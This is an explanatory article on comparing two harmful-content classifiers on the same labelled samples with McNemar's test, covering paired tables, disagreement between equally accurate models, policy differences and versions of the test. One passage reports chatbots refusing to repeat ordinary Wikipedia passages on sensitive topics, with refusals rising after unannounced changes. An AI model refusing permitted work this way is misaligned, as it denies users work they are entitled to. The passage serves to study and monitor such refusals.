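# Comparing two harmful-content classifiers on the same samples with McNemar's test

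## What does it mean to compare two harmful-content classifiers on the same samples?

A harmful-content classifier is a program that reads a prompt, a post or a chatbot's answer and either flags it as harmful or passes it. A company deciding whether to replace its classifier with a newer one usually runs both on the same labelled samples. McNemar's test is a statistical test for comparing the results. It uses only the samples that exactly one of the two classifiers gets right, and checks whether they favour one classifier by more than chance would produce.

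Social media companies run such classifiers on uploads and comments. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write that image classifiers used in child protection filter uploads, help investigators prioritize reported cases, and reduce investigators' exposure to traumatic images. Chatbot developers run classifiers on the user's prompt, the model's answer, or both. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes classifiers that run on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. They cover the user's words and the files, search results and stored memory that the model reads.

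The consequences of a flag vary between systems. On those Claude models, a flagged request may go to a less capable model. Elsewhere, a flag may hide a post, queue it for human review or count against the user's account. OpenAI's guide to its moderation service advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

Developers can choose from many classifiers. OpenAI's omni-moderation is free and covers text and images in 13 categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the service still ran a version from September 2024. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, as the company's latest safeguard model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard, a classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team that comes in three sizes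 and supports 119 languages and dialects.

gpt-oss-safeguard works differently from the others. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy behind the labels, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy as input together with the content and reasons about whether the policy covers the content. Researchers still measure newer systems against these classifiers. *PGuard* (November 2026) uses Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard as baselines, and *HaloGuard 2.0* (November 2026) uses Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard.

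### Scores, thresholds and reference labels

Many classifiers compute a score before giving a verdict. Omni-moderation returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, where a higher score means more confidence, along with a true-or-false field named "flagged". In OpenAI's guide, a single frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8. The threshold is the score above which a classifier flags an item. A platform with a threshold of 0.8 would flag that frame, but a forum for film fans might set a higher threshold and let it through. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more benign ones, so a classifier's results depend on the threshold used. They also depend on the version of the model. OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service, and that policies built on its scores may need recalibration.

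Qwen3Guard has a coarser control. It sorts items into safe, controversial and unsafe. Controversial items count as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

An evaluator checks each verdict against a reference label, which is the verdict, harmful or benign, that the evaluation treats as correct for that item. People often supply these labels. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested hate-speech classifiers on four datasets. For one dataset, about three annotators had judged each comment, and the researchers kept only the comments on which a strict majority agreed on yes or no.

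Each dataset's reference labels follow a particular policy on what counts as harmful. One of the four datasets does not count attacks on people for being male, white or heterosexual as hate. Another counts hostility over any innate characteristic, so the same insult could be labelled harmful in one dataset and benign in the other. The Qwen team's F1 scores suggest how much this matters. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. On prompts from the Aegis benchmark, the largest Qwen3Guard model scores 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On the ToxicChat benchmark, the same model scores higher in loose mode, with 82.8 against 68.9 in strict mode. Most likely the people who labelled the two benchmarks used different thresholds for what counts as harmful.

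### Counting one classifier's results

Take an invented evaluation set of 1,000 prompts, of which 200 are harmful and 800 benign according to the reference labels. Classifier A, the one already in use, produces these counts:

| Classifier A | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 160 | 40 |
| Passes | 40 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of harmful prompts that a classifier flags. For A, it is 160 out of 200, or 80%. Specificity is the share of benign prompts that a classifier passes. For A, it is 760 out of 800, or 95%. The 40 harmful prompts that A passes are false negatives, and the 40 benign prompts that it flags are false positives.

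Sensitivity is an average over the harmful items in the sample, so it can hide large differences between groups of items. Rodriguez and colleagues point to figures OpenAI published in November 2026 for its classifier of child sexual abuse images. The classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

Accuracy is the share of all items that a classifier gets right. For A that is 160 plus 760 out of 1,000, or 92%. Suzuki (2006), in *Conditional Relative Odds Ratio and Comparison of Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, a paper on medical tests, writes it as a weighted mean:

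accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

where p is the share of harmful items in the sample (in medicine, the share of people with the disease). Accuracy therefore moves with the mix of items even when the classifier stays the same. In Suzuki's example, a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 has an accuracy of 0.801 when 1% of people have the disease, and 0.899 when 99% do. If only 1% of a platform's posts are harmful, a program that passes everything is 99% accurate and useless.

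Real classifiers show a milder form of this. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 classified 86.5% of user requests correctly and Llama Guard 4 classified 83.9% correctly, but their sensitivities were only 63.4% and 63.6%. Each model therefore missed more than a third of the harmful requests, and these figures don't show whether both missed the same ones.

### The paired tables

Suppose that on the same 1,000 prompts, classifier B, the candidate, flags 170 of the 200 harmful ones and passes 752 of the 800 benign ones. Its sensitivity is then 85%, its specificity 94% and its accuracy 92.2%.

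It matters that A and B are tested on the same prompts, because a gap between figures from different batches might come from the batches. Suzuki makes the same point about patients, and says it is better to give both tests to the same people because differences between groups can distort the comparison. The effect can be large, as results from Paschalides and colleagues show. They scored their models with a version of F1 that weights hateful and non-hateful texts equally and runs from 0 to 1. On comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, a small model named Decider scored 0.801 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 0.682. On texts that people had written to fool classifiers, Decider scored 0.586 and Sol 0.897. Testing each model on a different one of these datasets would have put Sol ahead by 0.096 either way, even though Decider did better on the comments.

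Besides using the same prompts, the comparison has to match A's and B's results on each prompt. Separate tables of counts for A and B show that B catches ten more harmful prompts, but not which ones. B might catch everything A catches and ten more, or it might miss thirty that A catches but catch forty that A misses. These situations are very different for the people who run the platform, even though A's sensitivity is 80% and B's is 85% in both.

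In a paired comparison, the evaluator matches the two classifiers' verdicts on each item before counting. Each item then falls into one of four cells in a table: both classifiers right, only A right, only B right, or both wrong. The evaluator makes separate tables for harmful and benign items, because the right verdict is to flag a harmful item and to pass a benign one.

| Harmful prompts (200) | B right (flags) | B wrong (passes) |
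|---|---|---|
| A right (flags) | 150 | b_H = 10 |
| A wrong (passes) | c_H = 20 | 20 |

| Benign prompts (800) | B right (passes) | B wrong (flags) |
|---|---|---|
| A right (passes) | 730 | b_N = 30 |
| A wrong (flags) | c_N = 22 | 18 |

We write b for the number of items that only A gets right and c for the number that only B gets right, with subscript H for harmful items and N for benign ones. An item is discordant if exactly one classifier gets it right. Here, 30 harmful prompts and 52 benign ones are discordant, and McNemar's test uses only these.

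Adding up the rows and columns of the paired tables gives the separate tables. In the harmful table, the top row gives A's correct flags, 150 + 10 = 160, and the left column gives B's, 150 + 20 = 170. In the benign table, the same sums give 730 + 30 = 760 for A and 730 + 22 = 752 for B.

The paired table cannot be recovered from the totals, as Suzuki notes. If an evaluator has kept only the totals, 160 correct flags for A and 170 for B out of 200 harmful prompts, the number of prompts that both classifiers catch could be anything from 130 to 160. At 160, b_H is 0 and c_H is 10, so B catches everything that A does. At 130, b_H is 30 and c_H is 40, and every harmful prompt is caught by at least one classifier. Thirty-one different paired tables fit these totals. In all of them c_H minus b_H is 10, but b_H and c_H themselves vary. An evaluator who may want them later has to save each classifier's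 verdict on each item.

Paschalides and colleagues kept the individual verdicts. They ran each model with and without a written definition of hate speech, which in effect makes two classifiers. On 4,120 texts written to fool classifiers, adding the definition changed 21% of one model's verdicts. It corrected 7% of all verdicts and made another 14% wrong. The overall score fell by 7.2 points, but that summary doesn't show that the definition also corrected the verdicts on roughly 290 texts.

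### Chance, and the decision

The 200 harmful prompts are a sample, and another 200 would give somewhat different counts, so B's lead of ten might be luck. Statisticians have two standard ways to express how far luck could account for a result.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two classifiers were equally good on items of this kind. A small p-value, by convention one below 0.05, means chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. The p-value is not the probability that the classifiers are equally good, and it does not measure how large or important the gap is.

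A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true difference in scores. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true difference in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. Paschalides and colleagues calculated their intervals by drawing 10,000 new test sets at random from the original one and recalculating the difference each time. They widened the intervals to allow for their many comparisons, and counted a difference as a gain only if the whole interval was above zero.

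Companies often make such replacement decisions. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier that guards Claude Fable 5 against misuse in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the change cut the number of biology-related requests sent to a less capable model by about 85%, and the company checked that the new classifier would still generally respond to harmful content.

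In November OpenAI released the child-safety image classifier, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives the company's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Reviewers would then have fewer images to check. But the two classifiers may not find the same abusive images, and comparing totals can't show whether the new one misses some that the old one caught.

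In the invented example, the operator of classifier A has a harder time deciding whether to switch to B, because B is better on harmful prompts and slightly worse on benign ones. B would catch 20 harmful prompts that A misses, but miss 10 that A catches. It would also avoid wrongly flagging 22 benign prompts that A flags, but wrongly flag 30 that A doesn't.

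## Can two classifiers with identical sensitivity and specificity disagree on individual items?

Yes, because sensitivity and specificity measure how many items a classifier gets right, and two classifiers can reach the same totals on different items. If each catches 90% of the harmful prompts, they may miss the same 10% or a different 10%.

### How much disagreement equal scores allow

A correctly flags the harmful items that both classifiers catch, plus the b_H items that only A catches. B correctly flags the same shared items plus the c_H items that only B catches, so their sensitivities are equal exactly when b_H = c_H. Likewise, their specificities are equal exactly when b_N = c_N. The two numbers in each pair can both be zero or both be large, so classifiers with identical sensitivity and specificity can disagree on no items or on many.

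There is a limit to how large. An item that only A gets right is an item that B misses, so b_H can't exceed the number of harmful items that B misses. Nor can it exceed the number that A catches. If both classifiers have sensitivity s, B misses a share 1 − s of the harmful items and A catches a share s, so b_H is at most the smaller of these shares. The same limit holds for c_H, and the disagreement rate on harmful items can lie anywhere in this range:

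0 ≤ disagreement rate ≤ 2 × min(s, 1 − s)

The disagreement rate on harmful items is zero when both classifiers miss exactly the same ones. If the sensitivity s is at least one half, the rate reaches its upper limit when the classifiers have no misses in common. The same formula applies to benign items, with specificity in place of s.

Independence is a useful reference point within this range. It means that knowing A missed a harmful item gives no information about whether B missed it. A is then right and B wrong on a share s(1 − s) of the harmful items, and B is right and A wrong on an equal share, so the disagreement rate is 2s(1 − s).

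On a sample of 500 harmful and 2,000 benign items, two classifiers that both have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity each miss 50 harmful items and wrongly flag 100 benign ones.

| | Same errors | Independent errors | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: both right | 450 | 405 | 400 |
| Harmful: only A right (b_H) | 0 | 45 | 50 |
| Harmful: only B right (c_H) | 0 | 45 | 50 |
| Harmful: both wrong | 50 | 5 | 0 |
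| Benign: both right | 1,900 | 1,805 | 1,800 |
| Benign: only A right (b_N) | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| Benign: only B right (c_N) | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| Benign: both wrong | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Items with different verdicts | 0 | 280 | 300 |

If the errors never coincide, the classifiers disagree on 100 harmful items and 200 benign ones. Independent errors produce nearly as much disagreement, because accurate classifiers make few errors and so rarely misclassify the same item by chance. Here they would share 5 errors on the harmful items and 5 on the benign ones. An evaluator with only the four scores couldn't tell which column applied, and McNemar's test would favour neither classifier in any column, because b always equals c.

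The limit on disagreement shrinks as classifiers improve. Two classifiers with 99% sensitivity can disagree on at most 2% of harmful items. In the RealGuard evaluation, Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 had sensitivities of 63.4% and 63.6% on user requests, so they could disagree on anywhere from 0.2% to 73% of the harmful requests.

Two classifiers with the same sensitivity and specificity can't disagree on individual items if they differ only in threshold. If B is A with a lower threshold, B flags everything that A flags, so the two can match on both measures only if they flag exactly the same items. Score-based classifiers that match on both measures and still disagree must rank some items in a different order.

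### Predictive multiplicity

Machine-learning researchers have studied such disagreement mostly in models with equal accuracy. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) use the term "predictive multiplicity" to mean that models with almost equal accuracy make conflicting predictions on the same items.

Their smallest example has 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square. The positive points are at two opposite corners and the negative points are at the other two. A linear classifier divides the square with a straight line, which can get at most three corners right, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. Four classifiers achieve this. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, and at least one pair disagrees on each of the 100 points.

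If we read positive as harmful in this example, two of the four classifiers flag all the harmful points and half of the benign ones, so both have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 50%. But they flag opposite halves of the benign points, so they disagree on every one of them.

Marx and colleagues also prove a limit on how often two models of nearly equal accuracy can disagree. If the model in use has an error rate of e, and a competitor's error rate is at most ε higher, the two can disagree on at most 2e + ε of the items. In the table above, each classifier makes 150 errors on 2,500 items, or 6%. With ε at zero, the limit is 12%, or 300 items, which is the number in the last column.

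Disagreement on real data can come fairly close to such limits. On a dataset about criminal reoffending, the researchers found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of the people. When they counted everyone whose prediction would change under at least one such competitor, the figure rose to 44%. An operator considering a particular replacement needs the first kind of figure, while the second shows how many people's outcomes depended on the original choice of model.

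### Random choices in training

The clearest evidence in content moderation comes from *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained one toxicity model 40 times on ToxiGen, a dataset in which most of the toxic statements are implicit. Between runs they changed only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the model's final layer and the order of the training examples. They dropped five runs that were too inaccurate compared with a public reference model, and treated the remaining 35 as equally good.

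Across four test datasets, two of these models disagreed on an average of 8.3% of texts, which is the rate a platform should expect if it swaps one of them for another. At least two of the 35 models disagreed on 34.2% of texts. That share grows with the number of models compared, and most of the disagreements were lopsided, with about 5 models opposing the other 30 on an average disputed text. A second toxicity model with different training data gave similar results. Gomez and colleagues kept 16 of 20 runs, which had an average disagreement of 6.9% and at least one conflict on 23.9% of texts.

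The reference model was 83.4% accurate on ToxiGen's own test items. Two models of that accuracy with independent errors would disagree on about 28% of items, but the retrained models disagreed on only 6.8%. They therefore shared most of their errors, and only a minority depended on the seed. This experiment does not directly test models with equal sensitivity and specificity, because Gomez and colleagues matched their models on overall accuracy. Some of the disagreement may come from some models flagging more items of both kinds, harmful and benign.

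The rate of conflicting verdicts varied by subject. The ToxiGen models gave conflicting verdicts on about 35% of statements attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of misogynist or misandrist statements. The differences were larger in the second set of models, which gave conflicting verdicts on racist statements more than twice as often as on misogynist or misandrist ones.

Unclear texts explain only part of the disagreement between the models. Gomez and colleagues checked this with two datasets in which several people had judged each text. The models disagreed more where the annotators had split, but they also gave conflicting verdicts on texts that every annotator had labelled the same way.

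### Different policies

Platforms usually compare classifiers from different developers rather than two runs of the same training program, and these classifiers follow different policies on what counts as harmful.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ran three classifiers on the answers that five chatbots gave to 346 harmful questions. The classifiers flagged similar shares of the answers overall (14.1% for Llama Guard 3, 16.9% for Google's ShieldGemma and 19.6% for the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard), but very different shares by type of harm.

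| Share of answers flagged | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All questions | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

Policy differences probably explain much of this. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content, and fraud doesn't fit well under any of these, while WildGuard has a broad category for malicious uses. The level of agreement between Llama Guard and ShieldGemma implies that they gave different verdicts on roughly 14% of answers, although their overall flagging rates differ by less than three percentage points. These rates don't show which classifier was more often correct.

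The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how differences in policy affect scores. On prompts from the Aegis benchmark, WildGuard has an F1 score of 89.4 and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma has 70.3. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark the order reverses, with 72.1 for WildGuard and 82.1 for ShieldGemma. The Qwen team found WildGuard too restrictive for that benchmark's policy. Policies also differed more on prompts than on responses. The team suggests that some policies allow borderline prompts, on the assumption that the chatbot will answer safely, while others block anything risky before it reaches the chatbot.

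An experiment by Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, comes closer to isolating the effect of policy than comparisons between products can, because products also differ in design and training data. They ran Llama Guard 4 on posts from the social network Bluesky, first with the model's built-in policy and then with Bluesky's. On posts from verified organisations, all of which human annotators had judged safe, the model flagged 15.3% under its own policy and 4.5% under Bluesky's. On posts that Bluesky's moderation service had already labelled, the share of harmful posts the model caught rose from 53% to 61%. Changing only the policy text therefore removed some flags and added others.

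Some policy differences concern a single feature of a text. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million sentences, made by inserting the names of 125 groups into the same templates. Mistral's moderation service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. For sentences that praised Black people but used a slur for them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of 0.855 or more and OpenAI's service gave 0.142 or less. A platform could reasonably want either treatment, since one forum might ban slurs in any context and another might allow people to reclaim them.

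Most of the systems in that study date from 2024, and the researchers did not match them on accuracy. Differences in scores can also overstate differences in verdicts because each system uses its own scale. Mistral's service flagged sentences that scored above 0.629, while OpenAI's threshold appeared to be about 0.40.

A developer's policy may also follow national politics. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked chatbots to repeat passages from Wikipedia and ran the same passages through OpenAI's moderation service. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, often refused to repeat passages on topics that are sensitive in China, while OpenAI's systems showed no such pattern. They also detected unannounced changes. In August 2025, for example, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more of the passages about Israel. A classifier's verdicts on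 the same items can therefore change without any decision by the platform that uses it.

### Different training data

Two developers could write the same policy and still train on different examples. The Qwen team tested one aspect of this by changing the mix of labels. A model trained on twice the proportion of safe items was more permissive than one trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, and it passed some borderline items that the other flagged. The team used this effect by training pairs of models on different mixes and labeling an item "controversial" when the two models' verdicts conflicted.

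This kind of change acts much like a change of threshold. The verdicts mostly move in one direction, so sensitivity falls as specificity rises. Two classifiers with equal sensitivity and specificity can disagree only if each is right on some items that the other gets wrong. This could happen if their training sets cover different subjects, for example if one contains many cases of fraud and the other many cases of harassment.

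*Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives indirect evidence that training data affects whether classifiers agree. It compared four harmfulness classifiers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Most pairs scored below 0.20, and the highest score was 0.384. The researchers attribute the few higher values to shared training data or similar designs, but the comparison can't separate these explanations, and the classifiers were not equally accurate.

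### The same policy, read differently

In the most relevant recent case for a platform, Majumdar and colleagues gave several general-purpose models Bluesky's policy, which is about 3,000 words long, and asked them to label posts. Two of the models, gemma4 and qwen3.5, scored almost the same on posts that Bluesky had already labelled. Gemma4 caught 97% of the harmful posts, and 87% of its flags were correct. Qwen3.5 caught 96%, and 88% of its flags were correct.

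The two models still gave different labels to a noticeable minority of these posts. Gwet's AC1, an agreement statistic with a maximum of 1, was 0.78. The models chose among eleven labels, so this figure understates their agreement for a platform that only needs to flag or pass posts. Where gemma4 labelled adult content "sexual", qwen3.5 often chose "porn", and both labels count as flags. In other cases one model flagged a post and the other passed it, most often when gemma4 labelled it rude and qwen3.5 labelled it safe.

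The researchers asked each model to quote the rules behind its decisions. When the models disagreed about rudeness, Gemma4 tended to quote the definition of rude content, while Qwen3.5 tended to quote the exceptions, which allow harsh criticism with substance and crude language that isn't aimed at a person or group. The models produced these quotations after deciding, so they may not reveal what drove the decisions, but they do show that the policy contains support for both verdicts.

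Two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision. When one model had chosen "rude" and the other "safe", the researchers agreed only 40% of the time. For such posts, the reference label may depend on who assigned it, and so the choice of labeller may also change which classifier gets more of them right.

### Whose verdicts change

Suppose a platform replaces A with B in the 2,500-item example, and their errors never coincide. B misses 50 harmful posts that A would have caught and catches 50 that A would have missed. A hundred people can now publish harmless posts that A would have flagged, but a hundred others have theirs flagged. Sensitivity stays at 90% and specificity at 95%.

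The people harmed are therefore those whose benign posts are newly flagged, and the readers and targets of harmful posts that now get through. Gomez and colleagues argue that a wrongful removal is just as serious for the person affected even if the same model corrected an error elsewhere. Marx and colleagues conclude that people whose outcomes depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result. In practice, these people can't identify themselves, because one model's verdicts don't show which ones another model would have reversed. Finding them requires comparing the two models' verdicts on the same items. For a platform deciding between A and B, the discordant items are a sample of the affected cases.

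The losses may also fall on particular groups. If B catches more racist abuse than A but less homophobic abuse, overall sensitivity can stay the same even though gay people are less protected. Judging by the table of flagged answers, a developer who replaced Llama Guard 3 with ShieldGemma would lose nearly all flags on answers about fraud and get twice as many on answers about chemical weapons.

How arbitrary these disagreements are depends on their cause. Gomez and colleagues compare their retrained models to judges who flip a coin in 34% of cases, and argue that restrictions on speech should follow rules. The models' decisions are less random than a fair coin flip, since about 30 of 35 models agreed on the average disputed text. But when a post's removal depends on the random seed, the platform has no reason to give the person who wrote it.

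When the disagreement comes from stated policies, however, each verdict has a reason that a user can read and dispute, and the platform can choose the policy it prefers. For example, A's policy might ban all slurs while B's allows people to reclaim them. Gomez and colleagues write that the 34% would not violate fair procedure or freedom of expression if clear and explainable differences in decision-making accounted for it. They make an exception for discrimination, and consider it unfair if some groups face more conflicting verdicts than others, even when the differences have an explanation.

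The reply helps a platform only if one of the stated policies is the platform's own. The platform's reference labels follow its own rules, so when B flags a post because B's developer has a stricter policy, the comparison correctly counts that flag as an error. The reply is also weaker for disputes like the one between gemma4 and qwen3.5, where both models worked from the same text and the platform has yet to decide how its policy's exceptions apply.

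## What does McNemar's test calculate?

McNemar's test calculates a p-value, the probability of a split between b and c at least as uneven as the observed one if neither classifier were better. In the invented example, A alone was right on 10 harmful prompts and B alone on 20. The p-value is between 0.07 and 0.10, depending on the version of the test, so by the usual 0.05 convention B's lead on harmful prompts could still be luck.

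### Two percentages from the same items

The test is named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar. His 1947 paper, *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gives formulas for judging the difference between two percentages from the same subjects. The ordinary method assumes two separate groups and adds their sampling errors. Navarro and Foxcroft's statistics textbook explains that this fails when 100 people each answer a question twice. The 200 answers are not independent, because someone who says yes the first time is more likely to say yes the second time.

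Classifiers have the same problem. A prompt that is hard for A is often hard for B, so a sample with many hard prompts lowers both sensitivities together, and the gap between them changes less than either score. Treating the scores as independent therefore overstates the chance error in the gap. In the example, B leads by 5 percentage points on harmful prompts. The separate-groups method gives this lead a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 3.8 points and a p-value of 0.19. Taking the pairing into account reduces the standard error to 2.7 points and the p-value to 0.07.

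The difference can be larger in practice. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether compressing language models to make them cheaper to run reduces their accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, a model has 50% accuracy and compression switches 10% of its answers between right and wrong. Ignoring the pairing would then overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 lost only 0.79 points of accuracy, but the paper's paired test gave a p-value of about 0.00002.

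### What cancels out

Subtracting A's number of correct verdicts from B's removes the items that both get right, and the items that both get wrong never entered either number. Only c and b remain. With N items in all:

B's share right − A's share right = (c − b) / N

For the harmful prompts this is (20 − 10) / 200, or 5 percentage points.

The formula can also be used to check the data, since c − b must equal the difference between the two classifiers' error totals. An example in Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using H2OML* (2025) fails this check. Two classifiers predict which of 431 employees will leave their jobs, and the tutorial first reports 81 errors for one and 104 for the other, a difference of 23. But the counts used in McNemar's test are 22 and 17, a difference of only 5. The paired table contains 80 and 85 errors, so it can't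 be based on the same verdicts as the first totals. Most likely the software applied a different threshold when it saved the verdicts. The resulting p-value of 0.42 is correct for the saved verdicts, but it doesn't show whether the difference between 81 and 104 errors was due to chance.

### A series of coin tosses

If neither classifier is better, a discordant item is equally likely to favour A or B, like the toss of a fair coin. The count b is then the number of heads in n = b + c tosses, and it follows a binomial distribution:

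P(b = k) = C(n, k) × (1/2)ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The exact p-value adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as the observed one. If m is the smaller of b and c, then:

exact p = 2 × [P(b = 0) + P(b = 1) + … + P(b = m)]

When b and c are equal, p is 1. For the harmful prompts, n is 30 and m is 10. Thirty tosses of a fair coin give ten heads or fewer 4.94% of the time, and the exact p-value is twice that, or 0.099.

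We double the probability because a split of 20 to 10 in A's favour would have been just as surprising. There are several definitions of a two-sided p-value, which can give different answers in other problems. *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals* (Fay, 2020) proves that three common ones agree here because a fair coin's distribution is symmetric.

Kübler and colleagues leave out the doubling because they only want to know whether a compressed model is worse than the original. This is legitimate if the evaluator chooses the direction before seeing the results. In the example, a one-sided test of whether B is better gives a p-value of 0.049, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. An evaluator who chose that test after noticing B's lead would in effect be using a limit of 0.10.

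The exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant items. The most uneven split possible has all n discordant items on one side, and its p-value is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 0.0625 for five items and 0.031 for six. If B corrects five of A's errors and makes no new ones, the p-value is therefore 0.0625 regardless of sample size.

### The large-sample statistic

For larger counts, a normal distribution gives nearly the same answer with less arithmetic. The number of heads in n fair tosses has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. Subtracting the mean from b and dividing by the standard deviation gives:

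z = (b − n/2) / (√n/2) = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The second step works because n = b + c, which makes 2b − n equal to b − c. When n is large, z approximately follows the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square of such a variable has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, by the definition of that distribution. Squaring z gives McNemar's statistic:

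χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The test has one degree of freedom because, for a given number of discordant items, b determines c. By chance alone, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. For the harmful prompts, the statistic is 100/30, or 3.33, with a p-value of 0.068.

The denominator is the reason an evaluator needs the paired table. A flags 160 of the 200 harmful prompts and B flags 170 in every row below:

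| Only A right | Only B right | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.0 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.33 | 0.068 |
| 30 | 40 | 1.43 | 0.23 |

B's lead of ten prompts is strong evidence if B catches everything A does, but weak evidence if the two disagree on 70 prompts, because heads and tails often differ by ten or more in 70 coin tosses. The separate-groups method gives a p-value of 0.19 in all three rows. That is too high in the first two rows and slightly too low in the last, where the classifiers never miss the same prompt.

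### The null hypothesis

The null hypothesis, the assumption under which the test calculates its p-value, is that A and B have the same probability of being right on an item from the population that the sample represents:

P(A right) = P(B right)

Subtracting the probability that both are right from each side gives an equivalent form, P(only A right) = P(only B right). Both forms can hold even when the classifiers disagree on many items.

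Published descriptions of the test are sometimes imprecise. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025), which compares classifiers of biased news text, correctly gives the null hypothesis as equal error rates, but then interprets a significant result as showing that the models "differ in their prediction patterns". Unequal error rates do imply different predictions, but a reader could wrongly take a non-significant result to mean that the patterns are alike, which the test doesn't examine. The null hypothesis is also an equality between two probabilities, but some descriptions, including the news-bias paper and Stata's tutorial, write it as an equality between the two observed counts, which will usually differ somewhat even when the null hypothesis is true.

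The formula works for any paired yes-or-no outcome, so the evaluator has to make sure that "yes" means the classifier was right. MedCalc's *McNemar Test* compares how often two tests for deep-vein thrombosis were positive in the same 85 patients. Only the blood test was positive for 15 patients and only the ultrasound scan for 4, which gives an exact p-value of 0.019. The blood test is therefore positive more often, but without a reference diagnosis, the data can't show whether it catches more disease or raises more false alarms. Counting flags on a mixture of harmful and benign prompts would have the same limitation. Using separate tables for harmful and benign prompts avoids it.

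### The continuity correction and the mid-p version

The count b is always a whole number, while the normal curve is continuous. A year after McNemar's paper, Edwards (1948), in *Note on the “correction for continuity” in testing the significance*, proposed an adjustment:

corrected χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The exact test includes the full probability of getting ten heads. On a continuous curve, that probability corresponds to the area between 9.5 and 10.5, so the calculation should use 10.5 instead of 10. Moving b half a unit towards the middle also moves c half a unit, which reduces the gap between them by one. For the harmful prompts, the corrected statistic is 81/30, or 2.7, and its p-value of 0.100 is close to the exact 0.099.

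The corrected version also shares a weakness of the exact test. Both produce fewer false positives than the evaluator has agreed to accept, and so miss more real differences. With 22 discordant items, a split of 6 to 16 has an exact p-value of 0.052, and the next most uneven split, 5 to 17, has one of 0.017. An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of a false positive therefore needs a split at least as uneven as 5 to 17, and runs a risk of only 1.7%.

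The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split on each side. Unless b and c are equal, this amounts to subtracting the probability of the observed count once:

mid-p = exact p − P(b = observed value)

For the harmful prompts, the probability of exactly ten heads in thirty tosses is 0.028, so the mid-p value is 0.099 − 0.028 = 0.071.

### Choosing a version

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) is the most thorough comparison of these versions. One of its examples is a study of 161 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, whose doctors checked for a complete response before and after additional treatment. Six patients had a complete response only before the additional treatment and 16 only after it.

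| Version | 6 against 16 | 10 against 20 (harmful prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.053 | 0.099 |
| Corrected | 0.055 | 0.100 |
| Mid-p | 0.035 | 0.071 |
| Uncorrected | 0.033 | 0.068 |

For the myeloma patients, the choice of version decides whether the result falls below 0.05.

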